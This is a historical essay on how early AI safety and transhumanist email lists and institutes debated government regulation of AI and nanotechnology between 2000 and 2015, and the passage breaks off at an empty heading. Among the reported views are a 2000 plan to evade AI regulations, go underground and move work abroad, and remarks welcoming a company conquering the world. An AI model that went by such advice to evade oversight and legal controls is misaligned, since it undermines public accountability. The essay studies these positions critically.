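# How early AI safety venues and networks viewed government regulation, 2000–2015

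## The question, the groups involved and the two ideas used to study them

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives roughly this as the simple definition but adds that researchers often use the term more narrowly. The narrower use grew out of a worry that machines might one day far exceed human intelligence and that nobody would be able to control them. Between about 2000 and 2015, people who shared this worry met mainly on email lists and at a few conferences and small institutes. Many of them were transhumanists, people who favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan.

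Governments now legislate on AI, and people from the early AI safety venues and networks take part in the debate. Did starting in those venues and networks lead the field to treat government as useless, dangerous or irrelevant, and did that attitude last? Regulation here means binding rules that states make and enforce, alone or together, such as licences, inspections, limits and bans.

"Useless", "dangerous" and "irrelevant" are separate complaints about government. Government is useless if officials cannot understand AI designs or cannot stop anyone from building them. It is dangerous if its rules slow careful developers while reckless ones carry on, or if states seize the technology for themselves. It is irrelevant if AI jumps from roughly human to far superhuman ability before institutions can respond, which people on the lists called a hard takeoff. Thinking government dangerous, rather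 than merely irrelevant, gives someone a strong reason to fight a law.

### The groups and the people who linked them

The oldest of the venues was the Extropians list, the email list of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, traces several of the field's main figures to it. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom joined in the 1990s. Other members included the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2005 he set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, and he later employed Sandberg and Drexler there.

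Yudkowsky built venues of his own. In April 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced an email list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity, a hypothesised period of very fast change after machines exceed human intelligence. Members were to pursue it "as fast as possible". According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, the first message on his next list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), went out on 6 February 2000, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed in July.

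These groups shared members and equipment. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky thanked the Extropy Institute for the use of its server for a live SL4 chat. In June 2006 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replied to Yudkowsky about two draft chapters for a book that Bostrom was editing. His message, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), went to SL4, to the successor of the Extropians list, to the World Transhumanist Association's list and to a list on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability across tasks. A month earlier, just before the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford, Hibbard had sent *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006) to a Stanford address.

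Wealthy and well-known people took an interest later. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who went on to co-found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), occasionally visited FHI. Ough recounts that Elon Musk praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and donated to FHI, and that Sam Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Musk and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI at the end of 2015.

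| Date | Group or event | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 or 1992 | Extropians list | Transhumanist email list, private until 1996 |
| 1998 | World Transhumanist Association | Membership body that Bostrom co-founded |
| April 1999 | Singularitarian list | Yudkowsky's restricted list for practical projects |
| February 2000 | SL4 | Yudkowsky's list on superintelligent AI and other radical technologies |
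| April 2000 | "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" | Magazine essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, urging people to give up some technologies |
| July 2000 | Singularity Institute | Yudkowsky's non-profit, since 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| 2005 | FHI | Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, which closed in April 2024 |
| May 2006 | First Singularity Summit | Public conference at Stanford |
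| February 2009 | Asilomar meeting | Panel of computer scientists on the long-term future of AI |
| 2014 | FLI; *Superintelligence* | A new non-profit on large-scale risks; Bostrom's bestseller |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference | FLI's invitation-only meeting on AI |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | AI laboratory, at first a non-profit |

The venues shared so many participants that their views are not independent evidence. If the same dozen people dismissed regulation on three lists, that is closer to one observation than to three.

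### Four choices for public policy

A simple way to sort the positions is by the "three broad public policy choices" that Hibbard (2003) listed in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, during an argument on SL4 about a possible law for AI. A society could prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it and regulate it. He said Joy favored prohibition, while the Singularity Institute and most members of SL4 favored unregulated AI. He wanted regulation, which he called the best of "a set of bad alternatives".

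Hibbard took part in the dispute, so his account of who believed what needs checking. In his list, "Allow it without regulation" covers both people who want no rules and people who want researchers or companies to write their own. The second position, self-regulation, needs a separate category because scientists can take AI risk seriously, draft guidelines, and still oppose government regulation.

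| Choice | The state's part | The developers' part |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Bans the technology and enforces the ban | Stop |
| No regulation | Makes no rules for AI | Build as they see fit |
| Self-regulation | Makes no binding rules for AI | Write guidelines and police themselves |
| Regulation | Sets conditions, inspects and punishes breaches | Build within the conditions |

Views on regulation could depend on timing. Hibbard, the most determined advocate of regulation on the list, thought it would be "counter-productive" at the stage AI had reached in 2003, and expected a serious need for it only decades later. Each person's position therefore has two parts: what they wanted at once, and what they wanted once machines became capable. A state can fund or build AI as well as regulate it, and Hibbard thought it plausible that the United States would run a safe-AI project on the scale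 of the Manhattan Project. A person may want public funding without regulation, but the four choices record only their view on regulation.

### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas wanted to explain how states come to agree on technical problems that their leaders do not understand. Part of his answer was the epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

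- values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would change it;
- tests of validity, meaning criteria of their own for weighing and accepting knowledge;
- a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

Such a community gains influence when a shock or a scientific finding leaves officials unsure what is happening, or even what their own interests are. The officials turn to specialists, who interpret the problem and rule out some options. If the specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view can outlast the crisis. Protection of the ozone layer is one of Haas's main examples. Specialists whose authority rested on atmospheric science framed the issue before negotiations began and identified specific policies for governments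 to adopt.

Nuclear arms control is a closer parallel to AI. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the international understanding and practice of arms control. Leaders had no past nuclear war to learn from, so they based their expectations on the experts' theories and abstract models. People who worried about superintelligent machines in 2000 were also reasoning about a catastrophe without precedent, but the arms controllers had governments that wanted their advice.

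Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups and social movements, whose members share values but not causal beliefs, and from professions, whose members share causal beliefs but not a commitment to particular ends. In the dispute over whaling, he separated the whale scientists from both the industry's managers and the environmental lobby. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on.

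If the early AI safety groups were an epistemic community, their members should have agreed on how advanced AI becomes dangerous and roughly how fast, and wanted the same thing from public authorities. A lasting split over takeoff speed would count against calling them one, as would evidence that some members wanted a ban, others wanted inspections and most wanted no government interference.

The shared policy aim is the hardest test to meet, and it is useful only if read strictly. A plan to build safe AI before anyone else does is a common project, but it involves no demand on governments. "Keep the state out" could qualify, provided that members worked for it with officials or legislators and did not just say it to one another. The 1999 charter of the Singularitarian list shows little sign of such an aim. Yudkowsky provided headings for publicity, business, projects, resources and votes,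 but none for law or government. The charter gives better evidence of shared tests of validity. It had a heading for objections to errors of reasoning, and it let members claim to speak for "Singularitarians" only after a poll had shown at least 80% support.

A further difficulty is whether these groups had recognised expertise. Ough describes Yudkowsky as outside academia until he wrote with Bostrom, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers on existential AI risk building an intellectual ecosystem apart from the universities. Being outside academia does not necessarily rule a group out. Haas included any profession with a strong claim to knowledge that society values, and Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research confined the concept of epistemic communities to groups of scientists. Ahmed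 and colleagues, in an abstract on the website of CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, apply the term to present-day AI safety. But Haas's mechanism requires someone in power to regard the group as experts. Bostrom's briefing of a United Nations committee in October 2015 meets that requirement, unlike an argument among subscribers to SL4.

### Boundary-work

Haas's concept concerns what a group agrees on, while the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how a group decides who belongs to it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists publicly separate science from non-science and what they gain by doing so, a practice he called boundary-work. Philosophers had long looked instead for the feature that sets science apart. Gieryn found three occasions for boundary-work.

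Expansion is the attempt to take over authority that another profession holds. Gieryn's example is John Tyndall, a physicist and public lecturer in Victorian Britain who wanted science to have more money and a larger place in education. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when competing with the clergy, but as theoretical and pure when competing with engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe little to laboratories. Against the engineers, he presented science as a part of high culture that needed no practical justification. Gieryn does not accuse him of lying, since science has both sides and Tyndall chose the one that suited each opponent.

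Expulsion removes a rival who claims to be an insider. Gieryn called this "monopolization" in 1983, but "expulsion" is the usual name in later work. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe taught phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, and told audiences to check it for themselves. The city's anatomists replied that only trained people could judge claims about the brain, and that Combe's theories were too vague to test. They won, and Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic or to form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

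Protection of autonomy keeps outside control away from people who already have authority and funds. In 1982, Reagan administration officials feared that open American science was helping the Soviet military, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at one engineering conference. A National Academy of Sciences panel answered that university research produces basic knowledge and that the leaks came from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. It concluded that university research should face no restrictions on access or communication. But when it discussed funding, the panel stressed how much basic science contributes to technology.

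All three can occur in debates about AI. Safety writers might claim that the future of AI is a matter for them, not for legislators or ordinary computer scientists (expansion). Computer scientists might dismiss talk of a singularity as science fiction, or people who ask awkward questions might be shut out of a list (expulsion). Developers might argue that the danger comes from armies, corporations or careless rivals, and that their own work needs no inspection (autonomy). People in the field still draw such lines. *What Is AI Safety?* notes that research on algorithmic bias and misinformation fits the simple definition of AI safety, yet people often treat it as marginal or outside the field.

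Gieryn's idea fits too easily, because almost any argument against regulation, even a correct one, can pass for a defence of autonomy. Better evidence of boundary-work would be the shift he found in Tyndall and in the Academy's panel, who described their work differently to different audiences. Boundary-work would explain little if someone gave officials, donors and critics the same account of AI and based the case against regulation on a causal belief that evidence could overturn. Researchers who asked for binding rules on their own work would be a clear counterexample to the autonomy form of boundary-work.

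The Singularitarian charter shows how hard the judgement can be. Yudkowsky vetted every applicant and barred discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle", along with philosophy and ethics. A member who doubted that anyone should hurry towards a singularity could not say so there. But Yudkowsky called the barred questions "entirely legitimate" and sent them to the Extropians list, which looks more like a division of labour than an expulsion. Either way, the rules also affect Haas's test, because a list that screens its members and excludes the basic disagreement will look more united than the wider circle was.

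### The limits of the sources

Much of the evidence for the early years is email, and email archives overrepresent people who wrote a lot. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years in the original archive, an average of 65 each. *List sociograms*, one member's attempt to map who replied to whom, found that a small core posted very heavily and that many of the "really influential" posters were outside it. The list also capped how much a person could post. Lee Daniel Crocker, quoted in *Re: META: List Overposting* (Dossy, 2002), defended the cap as a poor measure of quality but better than none. Counting messages for and against regulation would therefore reveal little about what most subscribers thought, and it would leave out those who only read.

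Parts of the record are missing or private. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, wrote as president of the Extropy Institute that no archive existed for the list's first five years. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, explained that the list had always been private until then, and agreed that this was partly so that people could speak without their views reaching an employer. In *Re: Nextropians*, More later reassured Yudkowsky that he personally held almost all the messages since 1991 or 1992, though this did not make them public. There is also a gap of about a year and a half between the public archives of the old list and its successor. Yudkowsky told Singularitarian subscribers to treat every message as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it public. The Asilomar panel and the Puerto Rico conference were by invitation, so outsiders know about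 them mostly from what the organisers and participants chose to publish.

Some of the most convenient guides are partisan. Hibbard's web page *SIAI critique* is useful for finding links to the 2003 exchange, but it summarizes the dispute poorly. In it, Hibbard accuses the Singularity Institute's side of "contempt for the democratic process" and likens the dispute to arguing with Marxists in the 1960s.

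Memory is even weaker evidence. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by a former SL4 member, places the start of the Singularity Institute "somewhere along the way", after the list had begun to die down. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates it to five months after the first SL4 message. The memoir also begins the story of SL4 with Yudkowsky arguing that AGI is dangerous by default, and omits that he was recruiting people to reach the singularity quickly less than a year before the list began. For the founding of FHI, Ough had to rely on a second-hand story about an Oxford dinner, because Martin had died and Bostrom could no longer remember which dinner was which. Documents from the time can be wrong too, but their errors are easier to catch. Yudkowsky's 1999 announcement gives the launch of his list as 11 April in one place and "Sunday, March 11th" in another, and only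 the April date fell on a Sunday.

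## The Extropians mailing list and the argument over banning dangerous technologies

The Extropians began with a magazine. Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student who had promoted cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), moved to the University of Southern California, renamed himself Max More, and founded *Extropy* there with another graduate student, T. O. Morrow. According to Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, its topics included libertarian politics from the first issue in 1988. More and Morrow started the email list in 1991 and the Extropy Institute a year later. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to Goertzel (2000), *The Extropian Creed*. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, described libertarians who wanted to live forever and to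 privatise the oceans and the air.

### Markets and the state in the Extropian Principles

More wrote the group's creed and kept revising it. More (1996) posted version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* to the list. The last of its five principles was "Spontaneous Order", the idea that order can come from many people's separate decisions without anyone planning it. He distrusted government partly because he thought that no group of experts could understand a whole economy, and that market prices carried more information than any person or organisation could gather. He also distrusted it because he considered coercion morally unacceptable, even when it was meant to benefit everyone or protect the person coerced. He counted democracy, along with feudalism and authoritarianism, among the systems that people were leaving behind.

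Max More was thinking mainly of people's experiments on themselves. Extropians would resist anyone who used the "institutionalized coercion of the State" to decide which of these experiments were safe. That reasoning is harder to apply to a technology that could kill bystanders, because most libertarians accept some restraint on people who endanger others. More did favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he did not explain who would ensure this.

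More soon had doubts about the fifth principle. In 1996 he told the list that newcomers found it confusing and might conclude that Extropians liked every spontaneous order. That September he planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership", which would still have included free markets. In October 1998 he wrote that markets were usually the best arrangement for the time being, but that he no longer wanted to make them essential. He added that even an economy without money would be compatible with the principles if someone could make it work.

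*The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More 1998) replaced it with "Open Society", which treats law and government as means to happiness and progress and supports the rule of law and whatever policies best keep a society open. More remained sceptical of "coercive political solutions" and of control by experts. Hughes dates this change to 2000, but More announced the near-final text on 21 October 1998 (More 1998, *Extropian Principles 3.0*), before all the arguments described below. Someone who accepted version 3.0 could support a law on dangerous technology if they thought it would work, which would have been hard to reconcile with version 2.6.

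The membership seems to have moved less than the creed. Hughes reports a poll of list participants from February and March 2002:

| Political identity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Libertarian or anarchist | 56% |
| US-style liberal to left | 18% |
| Other | 15% |
| Apolitical | 7% |
| US-style conservative or moderate | 5% |

Hughes does not give the number of respondents, and they were self-selected, as in any poll on an email list. The poll also recorded political labels, not opinions about any law on AI. Still, it is striking that a majority chose one small political tendency, and that more than two in five chose some other label.

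### The 1999 exchange on suppression

In September 1999 a member named Edwin Evans wrote that he would not object if governments banned the sale of assemblers, hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule. He argued that developing them would take a lot of money and organisation, so a ban in Japan and a few other countries might delay disaster. He added that regulation would become harder and more dangerous the longer governments waited.

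Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, replied both to him and to a group called the Transtopians, who wanted someone to monitor AI research and curb it if necessary. Yudkowsky warned that supporters of different technologies might spend their time sabotaging one another until one of the dangers killed everybody. Suppression might also hand the technology to the wrong people, with Iraq getting nanotechnology before the United States and an AI project having to work in secret, without "public supervision and error correction".

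Yudkowsky also predicted that nobody could frighten politicians about nanotechnology without drawing their attention to AI, genetic engineering and other such technologies. Campaigners who asked for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would, he thought, get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". He considered adding "Nonsuppression" to the principles of his Singularitarian group, though he was "still running the numbers".

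Yudkowsky's email signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians", but his argument did not rest on a libertarian objection to force. If the Transtopians got AI regulated, he wrote, he might have no choice but to push for regulation of nanotechnology. A day later another member, Mark, quoted him as saying that once the nanotechnology company Zyvex had a working product, he would support its "immediately conquering the world" to stop anyone else from getting one. Mark replied that the "control freaks" on the list scared him more than anything else about the future.

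Others argued about whether a ban could work. Den Otter thought there were better ways to curb AI than government bans, and Yudkowsky asked him to name some. Clint O'Dell expected people to continue the work in their basements despite a ban. Robert Bradbury explained that they might succeed because uranium mines and rockets are large, expensive and easy to see, while biotechnology and nanotechnology can work at very small scales. Evans, by contrast, had assumed that the work needed large organisations. If it did, enforcing a ban would mean inspecting far fewer places.

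Some members argued the other side. *Re: Techo Ethics*, a message from the same month, warned that libertarians who gave up every means of regulating megalomaniacs and terrorists would be at the mercy of anyone cleverer and more patient.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a much larger public with an essay in *Wired* about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that, unlike earlier weapons, the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons had come out of government laboratories and needed rare materials, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and knowledge alone might be enough to misuse them.

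Joy first considered other ways to avoid the danger. He thought moving into space would leave most people behind. Drexler had suggested a defensive shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the planet, but Joy thought it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He therefore proposed relinquishment, which meant that people should stop developing the technologies that were too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain knowledge.

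Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons. He called verification difficult but not unsolvable, and admitted it would be harder this time because the same research had both commercial and military uses. Inspectors would have to work online as well as in laboratories, on an unprecedented scale, and companies and citizens would lose some privacy. Scientists would need a code of conduct and the courage to report violations. Joy also had no great faith in government. In a note, he discussed an analysis by David Forrest, which he read as leaving only government regulation to protect people from nanotechnology, and called this "not a comforting thought".

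The Extropians began reacting to Joy's essay before many of them had read it. Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, wrote in from outside the list to recommend the essay as thoughtful, and predicted that most of humanity would come to share Joy's attitude. The first person to reply said that Extropians did not want an accident to kill everyone, but could accept a future in which people had changed beyond recognition. This person added that some, like the roboticist Hans Moravec, would not mind if machines replaced humans altogether. In a thread called "Luddites are everywhere!", a member named John dismissed the essay as "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was sad to find it in Silicon Valley. More, who had not read it yet, offered to pass on criticisms to a private *Wired* email list that included Joy.

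More gave his official answer in a May press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000). He argued that holding back would "shift power into dangerous hands" and would also be wrong, since it meant accepting deaths that technology might prevent. He did not mention markets or the state.

By June the list had evidence that its reaction was unusual. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a list member had expected the magazine's readers to attack Joy "as we have done here", but most of the 85 published responses were favourable. Even the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom More had recruited for his rebuttal, disagreed with Joy only about how much to give up. Kurzweil argued that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground, while giving up narrow areas would buy time to build defences. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he also recommended ethical guidelines and responsible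 oversight. The list member was less interested in such distinctions and expected Greenpeace and the Moral Majority to present their own demands as "relinquishment". Yudkowsky had made much the same prediction about his regulation bill.

### The Foresight guidelines

People close to the list had already been working on an alternative to both a ban and no rules. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in Palo Alto, started in 1986 in response to Drexler's book on nanotechnology. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, with a sister institute. The twelve participants included Drexler and Greg Burch, a leading Extropian. The workshop led to the *Foresight Guidelines*, which the Foresight Institute published in June 2000.

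Many of the rules were engineering requirements. Developers should never build a replicator that could copy itself in the natural environment. They could make replicators depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, or program them to stop working on a set date. They should encrypt a replicator's instructions so that any copying error would scramble all of them. Replicating systems should also leave records that investigators could trace.

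The participants wanted researchers and industry to adopt these controls themselves before governments imposed worse ones. Their model was the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded scientists had followed voluntarily. This was only partly self-regulation, because the NIH is a government agency and the scientists it funded had to comply to receive their funding. Zyvex's president, Jim Von Ehr, wanted a similar arrangement for nanotechnology. In Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), he urged funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow Foresight's guidelines.

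The group declined to endorse any treaty, reasoning that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. This argument assumes that those few could finish the work by themselves. If they could not, an imperfect ban would still delay the danger.

The participants did not apply the argument consistently, either. They favored self-regulation at first and possibly regulation later. They expected the guidelines to become specific enough to form the basis of a "legally enforceable framework", perhaps with random inspections and stiff penalties. They wrote that enforcement would be imperfect, but that unpredictable inspections and swift punishment might still deter people. By the sixth version, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight nanotech rd guidelines new version released*, the text called for government and industry to cooperate in enforcing controls.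 Forrest, whose analysis had troubled Joy, presented it at a meeting of a US Senate committee.

Although some people called Joy a Luddite, Foresight invited him to a session on the draft in May 2000. He proposed there that developers should have to carry insurance, and the editors took up his comments.

### "Turing Police", October 2000

The list's most direct argument about policing AI began with Eugene Leitl, a member who feared that self-improving AI would end in disaster. Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, challenged him to propose something realistic. Atkins thought superhuman AI was at most twenty years away and saw no prospect of "Turing Police", the force that hunts illegal AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. The institute published its own policy case the following year.

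Another member, who signed as Hal and whom others called Hal Finney, predicted a different future but did not say what ought to happen. He expected AI to improve slowly and companies to sell each improvement, so the public would know about the technology long before it became superhuman. If people feared it more than they wanted it, he thought they might well demand restrictions.

Atkins (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, thought governments would never outlaw a kind of software that had become a huge market. He also doubted that they could enforce a ban, because they would have to watch "every line of code" that hackers anywhere wrote, despite strong encryption.

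Finney replied that he had taken Atkins to mean that AI would arrive before the public knew of its dangers, and that he had misunderstood if Atkins meant that a police force would fail even with public backing. On that second question, he argued that the hackers would have to build an AI in scattered, anonymous groups, a job far harder than any open-source project of the time, for a distant and uncertain reward. He thought only people ideologically committed to AI would stay. He expected a few small, uncoordinated efforts, with much slower progress than in the open and a low chance of success. But he insisted that he was "predicting, not recommending", and that he did not want AI research to stop.

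This is the best answer in either thread to the 99.99% argument. A law that misses some people can still slow the work greatly if the work needs many people who can talk freely. But the answer depends on Finney's belief that AI is hard. If one gifted programmer could build AI alone, Atkins would be right.

Leitl came closest to asking for enforcement. He wrote that restraining people who might set off a catastrophe would be a "nasty, violent and responsible thing to do" and could reduce the number of places where one might start. But he thought policing would do more harm than good past an early point and would provoke rebellion. He wanted no regulation of AI until it approached a "threat threshold", and he hoped professionals would write their own rules, as Foresight had done.

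Leitl also noticed that Atkins had treated AI as purely a matter of software. Below a certain level of hardware performance, he argued, even perfect code would not exceed human ability. He asked how much hardware an average hacker would own by 2020. Because inspectors can count large machines more easily than they can read everyone's code, his point suggests a rule based on computing power, though he did not propose one. He also thought the internet as a whole already had enough power, so hardware limits would leave a gap unless someone secured the network against worms.

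Samantha Atkins, another member, thought a general ban on AI was extremely unlikely because people already depended on it. But she warned against building a superintelligence in a basement and springing it on the world, which she thought would cause the greatest fear and the worst reaction. She thought developers should build trust with the public as they worked.

### Hughes and the democratic alternative

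James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, made the fullest case within transhumanism against the Extropians' politics. He agreed that Joy's proposed ban was wrong, but argued that frightened voters would support bans unless "publicly accountable state regulation" assured them that new technologies were safe and effective and that poorer people would get them too. He compared these voters to trade unions, which resist automation less when workers can count on retraining and a safety net. He expected regulation to slow innovation at first but help it in the long run.

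Hughes found support in the World Transhumanist Association's founding documents, which Bostrom and several dozen collaborators began in 1998 and published in draft in 1999. They acknowledged that advanced technology might cause human extinction and called for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". In an accompanying list of questions and answers, they discussed redistribution through taxes and an international rule of law. But they thought openness to technology was wiser than prohibition and endorsed no political platform, so the demand for regulation came more from Hughes than from the Association.

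His reasons had little to do with controlling a superhuman machine. He treated the singularity mainly as a belief that excused Extropians from politics, because they expected it to arrive without anyone having to organise. David Berube, another writer he cited, gave more weight to the danger of accidents and had argued in 1996 that the possible misuse of nanotechnology required strong state intervention.

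Hughes was a participant as well as an observer. He became the Association's secretary, and some Extropians suspected him of using it to advance left-wing politics. He exaggerated when he wrote that Extropians generally dismissed talk of catastrophe. Burch, whom he quoted as a militant defender of the movement, had helped to draft Foresight's safety rules, and Leitl talked about little besides catastrophe. Hughes's point about their lack of political work was better supported. In 2001 the Extropians announced a Progress Action Coalition to oppose "neo-Luddites" from Joy to Greenpeace, which would have been a policy enterprise in Haas's sense, but in 2002 Hughes saw no sign that it existed beyond a press release.

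### Libertarian belief or doubt about enforcement

Most of the arguments in the two threads were practical. Yudkowsky worried about secrecy, hostile states and laws that spread. Atkins asked how anyone could police code. Of the people quoted here from the October thread, only James Rogers distinguished practical objections from objections of principle. He called regulation "a fruitless strategy" and added that he disagreed with it "on principle", so better enforcement would presumably not have changed his mind. Yudkowsky's objections were the most clearly practical, because he was willing to let a company conquer the world and so did not object to coercion as such.

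Libertarian belief probably still affected which practical claims people found convincing. Anyone who has read that officials cannot understand an economy will readily believe that they cannot understand AI, or that a narrow bill will grow into a broad one. Members readily repeated the claim about basements and hackers, but Finney was unusual in working out how such a group would have to operate. Atkins and Leitl both valued the privacy that would make AI hard to police. When Atkins mentioned strong encryption and electronic privacy as obstacles, he added "(we hope)", and Leitl answered "We hope", although he wanted some enforcement.

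## The Singularity Institute's written case against regulation, 2001

In June 2001, eight months after Brian Atkins argued with Finney and Leitl about policing AI, the Singularity Institute set out its reasons for opposing regulation. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, explained how to build what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Most of the roughly 280 pages are about design, but the thirteen-page sixth chapter is about policy. In its headings, he put a minus sign after "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" and a plus sign after "Selective Support", his term for choosing a preferred technology and trying to speed it up.

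Yudkowsky (2000) had opposed regulation earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for people who already wanted a singularity. He advised supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI, or to "evade those regulations if they are successful". He also advised them to keep copies of their work in several countries and to bear in mind that they might have to move to Australia or even China. If a government banned AI completely, the programmers might have to work anonymously and "go underground". He later noted that much of the plan was obsolete, largely because he had come to think a private team could build the AI with fewer resources, but he did not list the advice on regulation among the obsolete parts.

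### What he assumed about AI

Yudkowsky expected the first superhuman machine to be a "seed AI", a program that could redesign itself, use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on. For design purposes he assumed that it would reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it would have its own advanced nanotechnology, and that the programmers would get no second chance. He called these assumptions "conservative" in the engineer's sense, as when a bridge designer plans for more and heavier trucks than anyone expects. But he also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

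He also assumed that safety would take little extra work. He predicted that even a rushed project would spend at most a tenth as many programming hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one.

He saw a danger in faster computers, which would reduce the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make one Friendly. At first only the best researchers would be able to build an AI, and he hoped that anyone that good could also handle Friendliness. Later any good hacker might be able to build one, and with enough hardware AI might appear by accident. He therefore wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after the hardware first made AI possible. He also wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because he thought success with AI would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce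 the dangers of AI.

He worried that people who find every existential risk intolerable will compare risks badly. In his example, a policy has a 5% chance of removing the risk and a 95% chance of leaving a risk of 90%. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, yet he thought frightened people might prefer this policy to a flat 20% risk. He made up the numbers, and the result depends heavily on the 90%. With that figure, the policy would need at least a 78% chance of success to be the better choice. If failure left a risk of only 30%, a chance of just over one in three would be enough.

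### Why he expected regulation to fail

Yudkowsky believed that people already had some protection because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI. He thought regulation would hand those researchers' decisions to a committee. This protection works only if skill determines which project leads, and if skilled researchers take the danger seriously and control what their project does.

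Elsewhere in the same document, Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt all three. Rising computing power would make skill matter less. When the AI researcher Douglas Lenat first switched on Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules, he had no safeguard against a hard takeoff, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the risk. Yudkowsky found this disturbing because scientists on the Manhattan Project had at least calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He also acknowledged that company researchers might have limited freedom to spend time on safety. Hibbard (2003) later made a similar point in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, arguing that wealthy organisations would decide what the strongest AIs valued.

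Yudkowsky also worried that Congress would choose rules that sounded safe but did not work. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory design feature included something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like the built-in laws that forbid Isaac Asimov's fictional robots to harm humans. He thought such proposals treated the AI as an enemy to restrain, whereas an AI that could rewrite itself would be safe only if it wanted to stay Friendly. In his own design, the AI would treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence that might be mistaken, so that the programmers could correct it later. He expected anyone who wanted absolute laws to see this as a loophole.

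This is a reasonable worry about a badly written law, but he offered little evidence that legislators would write one. He did not say who had made the proposals he had heard, and he cited no bill or hearing. He acknowledged that Congress might come to understand his theory, but wanted to see that happen before making plans that relied on it.

He also feared that a law would stop the theory from improving, because people would settle technical disagreements by political influence. He expected to improve his own design, and he was right. In *cfai doc in siai faq*, a LessWrong discussion, a participant called the 2001 text obsolete. A later proposal had largely replaced it, under which an AI would work from an extrapolation of people's wishes rather than their literal wishes. A law requiring the 2001 design would have bound developers to it after the institute had moved on. This is a good reason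 not to write one theory of safety into law, but a much weaker reason to oppose a law that requires records or tests, which an agency can demand without endorsing any theory.

### The comparison with modular code

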